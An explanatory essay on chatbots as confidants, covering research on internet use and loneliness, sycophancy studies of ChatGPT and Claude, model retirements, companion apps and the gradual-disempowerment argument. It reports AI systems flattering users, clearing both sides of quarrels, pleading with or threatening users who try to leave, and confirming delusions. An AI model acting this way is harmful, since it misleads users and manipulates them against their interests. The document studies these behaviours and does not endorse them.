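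Most of the harm then faded. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) reports a follow-up of 208 people from the original project, up to three years after they first went online. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) reports that more internet use went with rising loneliness in the first period but not in the second, and with more depressive symptoms at first but fewer later. Of the original harms, only increased stress remained.

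Kiesler and colleagues also followed a new group of people who had recently bought a computer or a television. Those who used the internet more tended to gain friends, see slightly more of friends and family in person, and become a little more trusting. As people got access over the year, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television. Most of the time online therefore seems to have come from television, which would put the model's diversion ratio near or below zero.

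But the results differed by personality. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who did so became lonelier. In the study of Chinese vocational students, AI similarly seemed to help mainly those who already had support from family and friends. If chatbots follow this pattern, a population's average loneliness could stay the same while the gap between sociable and isolated people widens.

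The early harm may have faded for several reasons. The first families may have been unusual because they had strong social ties to begin with, and the study had no comparison group without the internet. People may also have learned to use the internet better. The internet itself improved, partly because more people joined it. In 1995, few of the families' friends and relatives were online, so people often spent their time on the internet with strangers. A few years later, they could use it to email relatives.

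That last reason doesn't carry over well to chatbots. Once Tom got an email account, Ruth could use her computer to reach him, but if he starts using ChatGPT, her own conversations with it won't bring her closer to him. The effects of chatbots could still fade for other reasons, because people might learn when a chatbot helps and when to ring a friend, and some people will lose interest.

The second study also shows how quickly a long experiment can lose its control group. Kiesler and colleagues offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers. Within six months, 84% of the other half had got internet access anyway, compared with 94% of those with the offer. The two groups were so alike that the researchers gave up comparing them. Anyone who tried to keep a control group away from chatbots for a year would probably have the same problem.

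### The internet after everyone joined

The internet of the late 1990s is also a poor guide to the later internet of smartphones and social media. Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy (2026) studied 30 European countries between 2016 and 2024 in *Internet use, social media, and wellbeing*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026*. They found that internet use reduced wellbeing strongly for Generation Z, the youngest adults, and moderately for Millennials. It made almost no difference for Generation X and slightly improved wellbeing for Baby Boomers.

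The researchers used local internet speed to estimate the effect of internet use, because unhappy people may go online more, which would distort a simple comparison of heavy and light users. If a faster connection leads people to use the internet more but doesn't affect their wellbeing in any other way, differences in wellbeing between fast and slow areas reflect the effect of internet use. This method showed a harmful effect that simpler comparisons did not. The assumption is questionable, though, because places with fast internet may also have different jobs and house prices. A fast connection also gets a person's neighbours online, so the estimate may partly reflect the neighbours' internet use.

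Ozkok and colleagues found that internet use was good for people when social media was uncommon among others of their age and background, and became more harmful as social media spread among them. This suggests that the effect depends partly on friends and peers. Very sociable people also suffered more, perhaps because they had more time with friends to lose, whereas in Pittsburgh in 1998 extraverts had gained the most.

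Over the same years, trust in other people, trust in institutions and the frequency of meeting friends fell most among Generation Z and Millennial women. The OECD's nearly flat averages for trust in government could hide a similar fall among the young. But most of the period came before ChatGPT, and the chapter concerns internet use in general, so it can't show any effect of chatbots. The mechanism also may not apply to chatbots, because confiding in one doesn't let people compare themselves with their peers or see the parties they missed, as social media does.

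Even for social media, it is hard to know how much of a national trend the technology caused. In *International evidence on happiness and social media*, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) report that under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand now rate their lives 0.86 points lower on a ten-point ladder than under-25s did in 2006–2010. Yet in 85 of 136 countries, under-25s have become happier, even though young people use social media in similar ways everywhere. Helliwell and colleagues find stronger links between social media and unhappiness in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but not strong enough to explain the large falls there.

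### Time with other people since ChatGPT

Americans have been spending less time together for at least two decades, but the fall came before chatbots. The American Time Use Survey asks people to go through the previous day and report what they did and for how long. It gives these averages for face-to-face socialising:

| Year | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 47 |
| 2014 | 43 |
| 2015 | 41 |
| 2022 | 34 |
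| 2023 | 34 |
| 2024 | 35 |
| 2025 | 35 |

The figures for 2003 and 2023 come from Audacy's *Americans spend way less time interacting face-to-face*. The others come from Bureau of Labor Statistics publications, including *American Time Use Survey* (2025) and *Time spent in leisure and sports activities, 2022* (2023). Almost everyone in the 2022 survey answered before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the average has barely changed since. The share of people who socialised on a given day was 38% in 2014, about 29% in 2022 and 30% in 2025.

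This is good evidence that chatbots have not caused a large fall in the time Americans spend together, but it can't rule out a small one. In 2025 the Bureau interviewed about 6,100 people. Fewer than a third had socialised the day before, and those who had did so for almost two hours on average. Because the answers vary so much, chance alone can move the annual average by about two minutes either way, so the survey couldn't reliably detect the model's loss of 1.4 minutes a day. The Bureau also collected no diaries for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, when the federal government shut down.

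A recovery from the pandemic could also have hidden a loss. In 2022, some people may still have been going out less because of Covid. If Americans would otherwise have returned to 37 minutes a day by 2025, something since 2022 has kept them two minutes below that, and chatbots would be one of many possible causes.

The survey isn't designed to detect confiding in chatbots. It has no category for them, so Ruth's hour with ChatGPT would probably count as leisure computer use, along with video games and social media. If she was also watching television and considered that her main activity, the chat wouldn't count at all. If she had called Tom, that would have counted as a telephone call, which the survey records separately from socialising. People can also leave out anything they consider too private.

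Figures for time alone would also miss a shift from phone calls to chatbots. Our World in Data (2025) reports that Americans aged 15–29 spent about six hours a day alone in 2023, up from four in 2010. The survey counts people as alone whenever nobody is physically with them, even if they are on the phone. If Ruth typed to ChatGPT instead of ringing Tom, her recorded time alone would not change. The timing also suggests a cause other than chatbots, since time alone rose slowly in the late 2010s, jumped during the pandemic and had not come back down by 2023.

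Young people have seen the steepest fall in socialising. Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, reports that those aged 15–24 went from an hour a day to 35 minutes over 20 years. Young adults are also among the keenest users of chatbots, but the likely causes Pandey lists are older changes, such as smartphones, remote work, more comfortable homes, food delivery and the closure of places to meet. In Britain, the Resolution Foundation's *All by myself* (2026) finds that time alone has risen most among young men since 2014–15. That period begins eight years before ChatGPT's release, so the total rise can't show how much chatbots contributed.

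Evidence on friendship and loneliness is patchier. KU News' *People still have as many friends, just changing how they prioritize time* describes University of Kansas research that found no loss of friends, even though people spend their time differently. If that is right, less time together need not mean fewer friendships, although it may mean weaker ones. Striking figures about disconnection often come from a single survey. For example, NORC's *70 Percent of U.S. Adults Meet at Least One Criterion* gives a figure for social disconnection but can't show whether it was lower before chatbots.

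None of these figures shows a change in trend that can be tied to chatbots. If one appears later, the groups it affects may reveal more about its cause than the national average. *A Twenty-First Century of Solitude*, the working paper behind Atalay (2024), reports that between 2003 and 2022 the shift towards spending free time alone was stronger among men, less educated people and people in poorer households. People who confide in chatbots tend to be young and, in some surveys, better off and better educated. If time with friends began to fall fastest among well-off graduates in their twenties and thirties, chatbots would be a more plausible cause of that fall than of the decline so far.

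## What changes when so many people confide in the same few models?

Even if Ruth's conversations with ChatGPT took no time away from Tom, they would still change where she gets advice. If Tom always sides with whoever is talking to him, perhaps a dozen people get poor advice about their quarrels, but the same tendency in ChatGPT would affect a vast number of quarrels at once.

People also confide in very few products. In the Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT and 64% had used Gemini, so at least 47% had used both. Many people could therefore ask a second model whether the first was right, but similar training may make the second opinion less independent than it seems.

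Relying on one model raises the risk that many people get bad advice at once, even though it doesn't in itself make bad advice more common on average. Suppose 1,000 people each consult a different friend about a quarrel, and each friend has a 10% chance of giving harmful advice. About 100 people will get harmful advice, and the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. Now suppose all 1,000 consult one model, which has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes its advice about such quarrels harmful. There is a 90% chance that nobody gets harmful advice and a 10% chance that everybody does. The average is 100 people in both cases.

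### How training can produce flattery

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It is a particular problem when people confide in a model, because it usually has only their side of the story. But agreement isn't always sycophantic. If Ruth treated her sister fairly, ChatGPT should tell her so.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asked whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, praised the user's intention to clean up, while a human commenter pointed out that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. On average, the eight models in the study accepted the user's framing of a personal problem in 90% of replies, compared with 60% of human replies.

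Companies often train chatbots on human approval, which can encourage flattery. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the company adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Suppose people see two equally sound replies to Ruth and choose the more flattering one 55 times out of 100. Over many comparisons, even that slight preference pushes the chatbot toward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

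Approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After the models were trained on examples of good replies, but before they were trained on preferences, their scores on three tests of sycophancy were already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

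These open models were not trained on the reactions of millions of ordinary users, so users' approval may matter more in commercial chatbots. But if flattery is already in the example replies, a company can't remove it just by ignoring thumbs-up ratings.

### How often Claude flatters people who ask for guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real conversations with the chatbot Claude. The researchers sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In 37,657 of these, about 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The most common subjects were health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and money (11%).

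An automatic grader, also a Claude model, checked Claude's replies for sycophancy, such as giving in when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved. It flagged 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of all conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some of these, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness.

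Claude's rate of sycophancy is 16 percentage points higher in conversations about relationships than on average. Anthropic's explanation is that people push back more often in these conversations (21% of them, against 15% in other areas) and that Claude is more sycophantic when they do (18% with pushback, 9% without). These figures explain very little of the difference. If pushback adds 9 percentage points to the rate, having it in an extra 6 out of every 100 conversations would add only about half a point. Pushback may have a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships, or Claude may be sycophantic about them even when nobody pushes back.

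Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations in which users pushed back in these ways, and trained newer models on them. To test the results, it gave the new model the first part of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and graded how the model continued them. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

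This is encouraging, but Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training contributed, because many other things changed between the models. The test may also favour newer models. Anthropic chose the conversations using the failures of earlier versions. If Opus 4.6 was one of those versions, Opus 4.7 could do better on these conversations without being less sycophantic in general.

The percentages also depend heavily on the grader. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, had an AI grader and two people judge the same 100 replies. The AI grader marked 53% of them as wrongly accepting the user's framing, while the two people marked 31% and 36%. Anthropic's 9% could be wrong by a similar factor in either direction. The comparisons between subjects are probably more reliable, since the same grader judged them all.

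### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

Flattery matters more if it changes how people treat each other. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. They randomly assigned people to AI replies that either endorsed their behaviour in a conflict or disapproved of it. In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, on scales from 1 to 7:

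| Experiment | People | Task | Belief they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | Read one AI reply | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | Read one AI reply | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict | 800 | Chatted with AI for eight rounds | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The figures are differences between people who got endorsement and people who got disapproval. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. 50% of those who got endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got disapproval.

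People nevertheless preferred the flattering AI. They rated its replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted it more. In the first and third experiments, their ratings of how likely they were to use it again for similar questions were also about 13% higher. These ratings measure intention after one session, so they don't show that people came to depend on the AI.

The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show whether endorsement made people less willing to apologise or disapproval made them more willing. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattering AI with neutral AI in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, flattery had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may come from the benefits of honest criticism. If so, people who are flattered are still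 worse off, because they miss that criticism.

It also isn't clear how often people act on their intentions. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment in which people said they had followed AI advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a real donation with an AI, with another person or not at all. Participants found the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

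### When both sisters ask ChatGPT

Suppose Ruth and her sister both turn to ChatGPT on the evening of their quarrel. Ruth types that she has driven their mother to every appointment since March, while her sister criticises from a distance. Her sister types that Ruth arranges everything without asking her and then complains about doing it alone. Both accounts are true. ChatGPT tells each of them that her frustration is understandable and that she was right to speak up, so each expects the other to apologise.

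Klem and Peters tested how often chatbots tell both people in a conflict that they weren't at fault. They took 1,000 conflicts, each written up from both sides, and asked the consumer versions of four chatbots to say, without explanation, whether the person telling the story was at fault. ChatGPT cleared both sides in 45% of the conflicts, DeepSeek in 43%, Claude in 38% and Gemini in 21%. They repeated each test three times in new conversations, and the result was the same all three times for 91% of the conflicts. The contradictory verdicts were therefore mostly not random, and thousands of people with similar quarrels might well get the same misleading reassurance.

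Actual conversations may go better than this test suggests. The chatbots had to either blame the user or clear them, so they could not answer that both people had a point. The two accounts also differed in more than point of view. In one conflict, a 15-year-old was angry that his mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, it was a "much-needed night" with her coworkers. Someone who hears only her version might reasonably be more sympathetic to her.

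Flattery could do more damage when both people in a quarrel receive it. Suppose each sister has a 50% chance of apologising, and the quarrel ends if at least one does, which happens 75% of the time. If flattery reduces Ruth's chance by a tenth, to 45%, the quarrel ends 72.5% of the time. If it also reduces her sister's chance to 45%, the quarrel ends about 70% of the time. A study that followed only Ruth would not detect the second loss. The reduction of a tenth comes from the experiment on real conflicts, which measured willingness on a scale, so the true effect on apologies might be quite different.

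Tom might also have taken Ruth's side. Most studies compare chatbots with strangers on Reddit, who lose nothing by being blunt, whereas Tom wants to stay friends with her. So the difference between ChatGPT and a friend is probably smaller than these studies suggest. But Tom has met Ruth's sister and seen Ruth in other quarrels, so he is better able to notice what she leaves out.

Ruth is also upset, which may make a chatbot agree with her more. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports experiments in which seven models were less critical of a user's behaviour when they had information that the user had been feeling sad. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations may often have such information. Comforting someone who is sad is usually kind, but people may be most likely to ask a chatbot to judge a quarrel while they are upset, when a frank answer may be least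 likely.

### More alike, or further apart?

People who consult the same model could become more alike because they all pick up its habits, or move further apart because it agrees with each of them. Suppose two sisters rate how much care their mother needs on a ten-point scale, and Ruth starts at 6 and her sister at 4. If ChatGPT's answers lean towards 7 and draw each sister halfway there, they end up at 6.5 and 5.5, which halves the gap between them and raises their average from 5 to 6. If ChatGPT instead agrees with each sister and her view shifts one point further from the other's, they end up at 7 and 3, which doubles the gap but leaves the average at 5.

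Most of the evidence that people become more alike is about writing. *PersonaMail* (2026), a paper about AI help with emails, describes an experiment in which people who wrote essays with the same model produced essays that were more similar in wording and ideas. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a situation closer to confiding, in which participants discussed a dilemma with a model and then wrote their own advice about it. Their advice shared more words with the model's messages to them than with its messages to someone else about the same dilemma. It also covered a narrower range of ideas. Talking to the model also shifted people's values towards personal concerns, but only temporarily.

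That comparison shows that people pick up language from their own conversations as well as from the model's general style. Since no two conversations are the same, this could limit how alike people become. But if millions of people repeatedly consult a model, even a temporary shift in their values might keep returning.

There is also evidence for the opposite prediction. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) analysed conversations about 30 decisions and found that an ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's existing leaning. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single conversation with sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme. But the donation experiment shows that one-sided or persuasive conversations don't always change what people do.

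Both predictions could be right. Ruth and her sister might both start talking about "boundaries" and "emotional labour", and each use these words to explain why the other should apologise. A researcher could conclude from their language that ChatGPT had made them more alike, and from their opinions of each other that it had driven them apart. No study has yet measured both over several years in people who confide in chatbots.

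### When a model changes or disappears

A company can change a chatbot for everyone in a day, whereas friends change gradually and at different times. On 5 May 2026, while Klem and Peters were collecting their data, OpenAI replaced the default ChatGPT model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. Klem and Peters had to select the old model by hand to finish the study. Most users probably carried on with the new one, whether or not they noticed.

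Some people notice and grieve when a company changes or removes the chatbot they confide in. In February 2023, the company behind Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play, and many users felt that their companion's personality had changed overnight. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but restored it for paying users within days after protests from people who were attached to it. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that can still be several hundred thousand people.

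Knox and colleagues list "vulnerability to product sunsetting", the risk that a company will discontinue a companion, as a harmful trait. When someone's friend moves abroad, the person's other friends can offer comfort, since most of them are not losing a friend at the same time. But when a company withdraws a model, everyone who relied on it loses it at once, including people who met through an online group about it and might have supported one another.

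Keeping an old model available can also do harm. Yang and colleagues mention lawsuits against OpenAI over cases that included reinforced delusions and a teenager's suicide, as well as the backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. Removing a sycophantic model may protect some users and distress others, and it may do both to the people most attached to it. Longer notice would reduce the shock but keep the model in use longer.

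### What companies gain when people stay

Companies have a commercial reason to keep the flattery that people like. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without telling them which was which. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Offering users a choice of styles may therefore not reduce flattery much.

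Advertising could strengthen this incentive. A user who sees advertisements can bring in more money the longer she talks, whereas a user on a fixed monthly fee costs the company more. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was testing advertisements, while Anthropic had promised not to run any. According to OpenAI's figures, the share of messages about work on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. Axios suggests that personal use could be lucrative for advertising, as it has been on social media.

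None of this shows that OpenAI makes ChatGPT more flattering in order to sell advertisements. Companies that depend on subscriptions also have some reason to flatter users, because they want them to renew. But a reputation for flattery can hurt a company, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

Some companion apps much more openly discourage people from leaving. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. The companions produced messages coaxing users to keep talking, claiming to need their care and pleading for love. One generated a suicide threat when the user suggested breaking up. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his chatbot if he could no longer talk to it.

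Chen and Hiniker connect this behaviour to the companies' need for profit, but chat excerpts can't show why a chatbot generates such messages. It may have learned them from novels and real break-ups without anyone at the company intending it. The effect is much the same for a user who feels too guilty to delete the app. The company's intentions matter more in choosing a remedy, because better testing may be enough to fix an accident, but a law may be needed if the behaviour was designed for profit.

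People may also find it hard to leave chatbots that aren't romantic partners. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions with AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. Signs of disruption to people's relationships or goals were more common when the chatbot acted as a coach (25%) or guardian (19%) than as a romantic partner. However, the researchers inferred these signs from what people wrote, and for the Character.AI community they used only popular posts, which may be more dramatic than most.

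### Correcting a model for everyone

When many people confide in the same model, a flaw can spread to them quickly, but the company can also fix it quickly. If a million people had friends who always took their side, no one could correct all those friends at once. OpenAI reversed its flattering update for all ChatGPT users in a few days, and anyone who switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 presumably got franker advice about relationships without asking for it.

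Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. In October, OpenAI estimated that an update to ChatGPT had reduced unsatisfactory replies by about 80% when users showed signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot. Like Anthropic's result, this is a company's measurement of its own chatbot's replies. It doesn't show whether users went on to rely on ChatGPT less or call their friends more.

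Legislators have mostly required warnings and procedures for emergencies. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Companies must also remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they aren't talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish their procedures for conversations about suicide, and to tell users that a companion chatbot is AI if they might reasonably think otherwise. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that went further, requiring a reminder after two hours and banning companies from obstructing users who want to leave.

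Referrals to crisis services might save lives, but reminders that a chatbot is an AI probably do little about flattery. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people read identical replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but flattery affected their judgement just as much. Most people would also rarely see a reminder that appears after three hours, since even the heaviest user in Fang's trial averaged less than half an hour a day.

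Rules about design may be more effective, and they have precedents in other businesses that profit from people's wish for relationships. Chen and Hiniker describe how the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Match Group, a dating company that had used misleading messages about admirers to sell subscriptions. The resulting order restricted deceptive advertising and made subscriptions easier to cancel. A similar rule for companion apps could forbid a chatbot from pleading with a user who tries to delete it. Flattery is harder to regulate, because a law would have to distinguish it from deserved praise.

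Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to test for sycophancy before releasing a model. The results would depend on which version the companies tested. Researchers usually test models through the interface for software developers, but the public uses apps, which often include extra instructions from the company. When Klem and Peters used the developers' interface, ChatGPT cleared both sides of a conflict in 20% of cases, less than half the rate in its app. DeepSeek did so in 82%, almost twice the rate in its app. A regulator that tested only the developers' versions would have concluded that DeepSeek was four times as likely as ChatGPT to tell both sisters they were right, although the two apps were about equally likely to do so.

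## Why does this matter for the argument that humans could lose influence step by step?

Some researchers connect even a few minutes a week with a chatbot to humanity losing control of its future, through the argument for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which companies, governments and private individuals each choose AI over a human because it is cheaper, quicker or more patient. After enough of these choices, people have little say in anything important. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, whereas in the usual story of an AI catastrophe, a powerful system seizes control.

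### Why society serves people at all

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees this. People keep them in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Less obviously, these systems also need people in order to work. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to educate them and avoid angering them too much. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue instead of taxes, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

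AI could remove this dependence. Wages have made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and companies mostly produce things for wage earners. If AI did most of the work, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government could tax AI companies instead of workers, and police protests with machines instead of officers who might refuse an order. Strikes would achieve little if nobody needed the strikers' work.

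Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can't be relied on to correct each other. For example, if governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people who lived on those payments would depend on the state's goodwill at a time when the state no longer depended on their taxes.

The argument includes two degrees of lost influence. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live better than they do now but have a smaller share of influence. In *absolute disempowerment*, they may be unable to secure even basic needs and freedoms.

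| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live comfortably on investments or state payments but make few economic decisions | AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people struggle to afford necessities |
| Culture | Human art and ideas flourish at the margins, while AI systems make most of what people read and watch | People can't follow or influence a culture that AI systems make largely for each other, and that may harm people |
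| State | Services improve and people still vote, but their votes change little | The state pursues its own survival under laws that people can't understand |

### The argument about culture

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "culture" broadly, to cover beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. Their argument about it can be set out in five steps:

1. Ideas have needed human hosts. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels survives only if people keep passing it on. Ideas that helped people often spread better, and ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities.
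2. AI supplies things that are scarce among people. Few people have a friend with endless affection, patience and understanding, but a chatbot can offer something similar to everyone at any hour.
3. AI takes over human roles. People use it as an adviser, therapist, colleague or romantic partner, and get more of their news and entertainment through it.
4. Ideas can spread with less human help. As AI systems write and select more of what circulates, an idea can succeed because they reproduce it easily, whether or not it does people any good. Ideas may also change faster than people can learn to resist the harmful ones.
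5. People become less able to steer their culture.

Kulveit and colleagues class a world full of AI companions and advisers as relative disempowerment, and call it "not obviously bad in and of itself". They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little influence on the countries around them. They worry about how culture in a world of AI companions might develop, because people already fall for harmful ideologies and addictive entertainment, and might do so more often if they had less control over which ideas spread.

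*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and describes culture as the entry point for the whole process, because people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state through culture. If people came to think it normal to let AI make personal decisions, they might also accept a government that let AI make public ones. The paper treats the effects of social media algorithms on politics and trust as proof that this is no longer speculative. But researchers still can't establish how much social media has contributed to young people's unhappiness, so social media is a weak precedent for a confident claim about chatbots.

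### What happens when people influence each other less

Kulveit and colleagues don't explain in much detail how private chatbot conversations would weaken people's influence over their culture. One possible link is Knox and colleagues' idea that as more of a person's ties are to AI, other people influence that person less.

Humans can lose influence even if chatbots displace nobody. Suppose Ruth talks over important matters with four people, who all influence her equally. If she starts to consult ChatGPT as well, and gives it the same weight as each of them, the human share of influence on her falls from 100% to 80%. She still sees her friends as much as before, so her diversion ratio is zero. If her four friends do the same, only 80% of what they pass on to her from their own advisers comes from people, and the human share falls to 64% (0.8 × 0.8). In reality it would fall less, because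 Ruth's friends also tell her about their own experiences.

Knox and colleagues expect four consequences, one of which is that norms could freeze because people would feel less social pressure to change them. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call this value lock-in, which they describe as fixing today's moral and political views before humanity has had time to develop them. Suppose that daughters in Ruth's town do most of the caring for elderly parents, and many resent it. If they complain to one another, they may find out that they share the problem and start to expect more from their brothers. If each complains only to ChatGPT, each may go on thinking the problem is her own family.

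The same example shows why people might become less aware of others' suffering, and so less motivated to help. Tom has never looked after an elderly parent, and he knows how exhausting it is only because Ruth tells him. If she stops telling him, he may see less reason to offer her a Saturday off or to vote for better home care. Because Tom can't respond to problems he doesn't hear about, this consequence follows more directly from displacement than the other three.

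Knox and colleagues also expect that people would be easier to manipulate centrally. A government that wanted to change what Ruth's friends tell her would have to persuade each of them, whereas a company can change its chatbot's instructions for every user. They note that DeepSeek's R1 model misrepresents topics that are sensitive for the Chinese government, and that xAI at one point instructed its model Grok to restrict what it mentioned about Elon Musk and Donald Trump. These examples show that companies can steer what a model tells people, but not that anyone has used a chatbot's role as a confidant to do it.

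The last consequence is that people could become more alike, if chatbots nudge most of them towards similar choices. Knox and colleagues cite a journalist who let ChatGPT make her decisions for a week and found that it steered her towards common options. They accept that agreeable chatbots could also push people apart, but doubt that the two effects would cancel out.

Frozen norms and central manipulation could occur together. Norms would then stay the same until a company or government decided to change them, and the people who live by them would have less influence over the change. All four consequences are still hypotheses.

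### How often people let Claude decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct measurement. It covers 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Since a chat rarely reveals someone's real values, they mostly measured the *potential* for this. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

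| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude leaves a minor error uncorrected | Claude endorses questionable beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes things up |
| Delegated value judgements | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance |
| Delegated actions | The user asks for input on minor decisions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

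Ruth's question about whether she was unfair would probably count as mild. If she asked Claude who was right after every argument and accepted the answer, that would be moderate.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software, so the risk is concentrated in conversations where people confide.

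In some of these conversations, Claude labelled a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. In others, it wrote full romantic messages, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending, and users came back for the next message without changing much. Some users later regretted sending what Claude had written. Their recurring comments included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. The true rate is probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell Claude.

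Like OpenAI's message counts, the 8% doesn't measure how many people are affected. If each conversation about relationships carried an independent 8% risk, someone who had five in a year would have a 34% chance of at least one with moderate or severe potential. The share of people affected would be much smaller if a few people account for most such conversations, but Sharma and colleagues could not check this because they could not track users across conversations.

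The ratings are also rough. The model's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A grader that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it in every case except those a human rated "severe".

A more basic problem is that the study doesn't compare Claude's conversations with conversations between friends. Friends also call each other's boyfriends toxic and tell each other what to text. If 8% of such conversations between friends would get the same rating, Claude might not be reducing anyone's independence, though a single model would be doing what many different friends do now.

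Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. They don't attribute the rise to any particular model. One possible explanation is that people may have had fewer plain mistakes to complain about as Claude improved. If 30 out of 1,000 rated conversations have this potential and 400 complaints about mistakes disappear, the share rises from 3% to 5% without any change in how people confide. The share also rose within personal subjects such as relationships, so a shift from technical to personal subjects can't explain the whole trend.

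People rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them higher than average. Ratings were well below average when people showed signs of having already acted against their values, presumably because they had noticed the harm. But people who had come to believe something false gave higher ratings than average. Ratings are therefore an especially poor way to detect false beliefs.

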